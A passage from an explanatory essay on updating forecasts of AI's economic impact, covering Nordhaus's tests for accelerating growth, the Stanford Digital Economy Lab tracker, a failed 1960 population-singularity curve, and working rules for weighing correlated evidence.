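|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 24% | 10% |
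| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% |

Here each year without the effect makes the forecaster more doubtful that it will ever come, but also more inclined to expect it the next year, because fewer years remain in which it could come. By the end of 2026, the forecaster's probability that the effect will never come should have risen by only four percentage points, but by the end of 2032 it should be above 50%.

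### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus designed his tests for accelerating growth to make this kind of revision possible. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he wrote that he wanted a "running scoreboard" that would show whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating. He began with a model and worked out what it implied for figures that governments already collect.

The model's results depend on how easily information can replace labour and materials, much as the gains in Jones and Tonetti's formula depend on how easily one task can make up for another.

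Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attribute six indicators to the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper. They kept three of them for their own tracker. The table shows his results alongside the tracker's ratings of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of acceleration | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | No clear sign | Dropped as too hard to measure |
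| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Dropped because it could move either way |
| Information's share of capital rises | Yes, slowly | One series strong, two mild |
| Productivity gains that official accounts miss | No | Dropped as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus extended slow trends to estimate that a take-off was about a century away or later. In his model, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. That share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100.

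New data hardly change that date. American workers received 52.9 percent of business output in the second quarter of 2026, leaving 47.1 percent for everyone else. At the old pace, that 47.1 percent share would take another 70 years to reach 80 percent, in 2096. This extrapolation shows only what happens if growth does not take off, because the share would stop following its old trend if it did.

The negative results from the 2010s were also weaker evidence than they look. Hardly any firms were using capable AI then, so even people who expected a fast take-off later would have predicted ordinary figures. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant took the tests as evidence against an early singularity but still gave one a meaningful probability. The participant thought Nordhaus relied on fairly little, fairly short-term data and on a model with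 strong assumptions about what technological change looks like.

The Stanford researchers rate their twelve indicators by a fixed rule. For most series, they estimate the normal pattern from 1997 to 2019 and simulate how it might have continued without a transformation. They count the latest value as strong evidence of a transformation if it is higher than 95 percent of the simulations, mild evidence if it is higher than 80 to 95 percent, and contradictory evidence if it falls in the lowest fifth. A fixed rule prevents researchers from deciding how to rate a number after they have seen it.

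In July, two indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral. The six mild or strong ratings appear to favor the fast view, but one in five series, or two or three of the twelve, should rate that high by chance alone. Three of the series also overlap, since they concern software, research or computing equipment. The simulations also hold each series at its 2010 level, so a trend that was already rising in the 2010s counts as evidence. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing historical upward trends, which began long before ChatGPT.

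The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated output growth neutral, like productivity growth. Between its June and July editions, the lab changed only its rating for real interest rates, from neutral to mild. It described them in both editions as elevated but not decisively unusual, so a change of category in a single month may mean very little.

### Working rules

Forecasters should write down in advance what each view predicts for several dates. A record for the three views in the example might look like this, again with illustrative numbers.

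| If there is still no clear effect by the end of | Probability on the weak view | On the slow view | On the fast view | Fast view falls from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 22% |
| 2028 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 13% |
| 2030 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 5% |

Each row starts from the original 30, 40 and 30 percent, because a quiet economy up to 2030 already includes the quiet years up to 2026. With these numbers, a supporter of the fast view can reasonably keep it today but should have nearly abandoned it by 2031 if nothing has happened. The weak and slow views would still be almost level in 2030, at 46 and 49 percent, because flat statistics take a very long time to separate them.

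A forecast's intermediate predictions can show that it is wrong long before its final date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites this forecast, then examines how early an observer could tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. A curve of that shape through the 3 billion people alive in 1960 gives 5.4 billion for 1990, close to the actual figure of about 5.3 billion. For 2010 it gives almost 12 billion, but the actual population was only 7 billion.

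The size of the population seemed to support the curve for thirty years, but its growth rate would have been a better test. By 1990 the curve required growth of 2.7 percent a year and the actual rate was below 2 percent, so people could have seen that the forecast had failed long before last month.

Reports with a common cause should not count as separate evidence. Productivity may be flat, employment steady and executives unaware of any change all because most people use AI for a small part of their work. If someone treats these as three independent observations, each with the probabilities for 2026 in the table, the probability of the fast view falls to 11 percent instead of 22. The same applies to good news, since three record test scores may all come from one improvement in the models.

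Even two different observations can overlap as evidence. The worked example assumed a 0.5 chance of $100 billion in revenue if the fast view is right. But if the fast view is right and AI still has no clear effect on the economy, AI is probably behind schedule, which makes high revenue less likely too. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.4 would put the probability of the fast view at 35 percent instead of 40.

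Forecasters can also look for indicators on which the views make different predictions. Productivity growth is a poor indicator when it rises for other reasons, as it can when firms shed surplus staff. CSIS points out that the recent pickup came with slower growth in both capital and labour, so productivity has to be read together with investment. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise before a take-off, while the Stanford researchers think it would eventually fall because each machine would produce more. If supporters of the same view can't agree on which way the ratio would move, a change in it is almost no evidence for or against that view.

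Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose measuring AI's spread more directly, by the share of income that goes to the owners of AI software, data and computing, and by the cost of using that capital. They treat a falling cost as an early sign that firms outside the AI industry will adopt AI. But the cost could fall quickly under all three views, because AI companies compete hard even if their products turn out to be of limited use. A rising share of income going to AI capital in firms outside the industry would better distinguish between the views.

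That share is hard to measure. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, national accounts may record the payment as an ordinary expense, so the capital seems to belong to the software industry. A few AI developers also make most of the investment, so their behaviour can largely determine the totals.

The most informative evidence about the fast view may come from inside the AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates whether AI is already improving AI research strongly enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Its estimate falls below that threshold, though the paper stresses vast uncertainty in both its data and its model. Better figures on how fast the companies improve their algorithms and how many technical advances come from AI would narrow that uncertainty. People who hold the fast view should expect quite different figures from people who hold the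 slow view, and the difference should appear years before either group expects a change in GDP.

Finally, forecasters should allow for having misjudged the timing. When supporters of the fast view had given only a 10 percent chance of seeing no effect by 2026, the probability of that view fell to 4 percent. But they might have been right about the technology and wrong about how quickly firms would adopt it. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance of that mistake, in which case the chance of seeing no effect by 2026 was 90 percent. If the fast view is right, the overall chance of seeing no effect by 2026 is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the probability of the fast view falls to 14 percent instead of 4 percent.

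The later version then accounts for 79 percent of what remains of the fast view. Its supporters can keep some of their confidence in a large effect, but they should give up most of their confidence in the original dates. They also need to set the 30 percent, and new dates for the later version, before they see the data. Otherwise, they could explain every missing effect as a delay.
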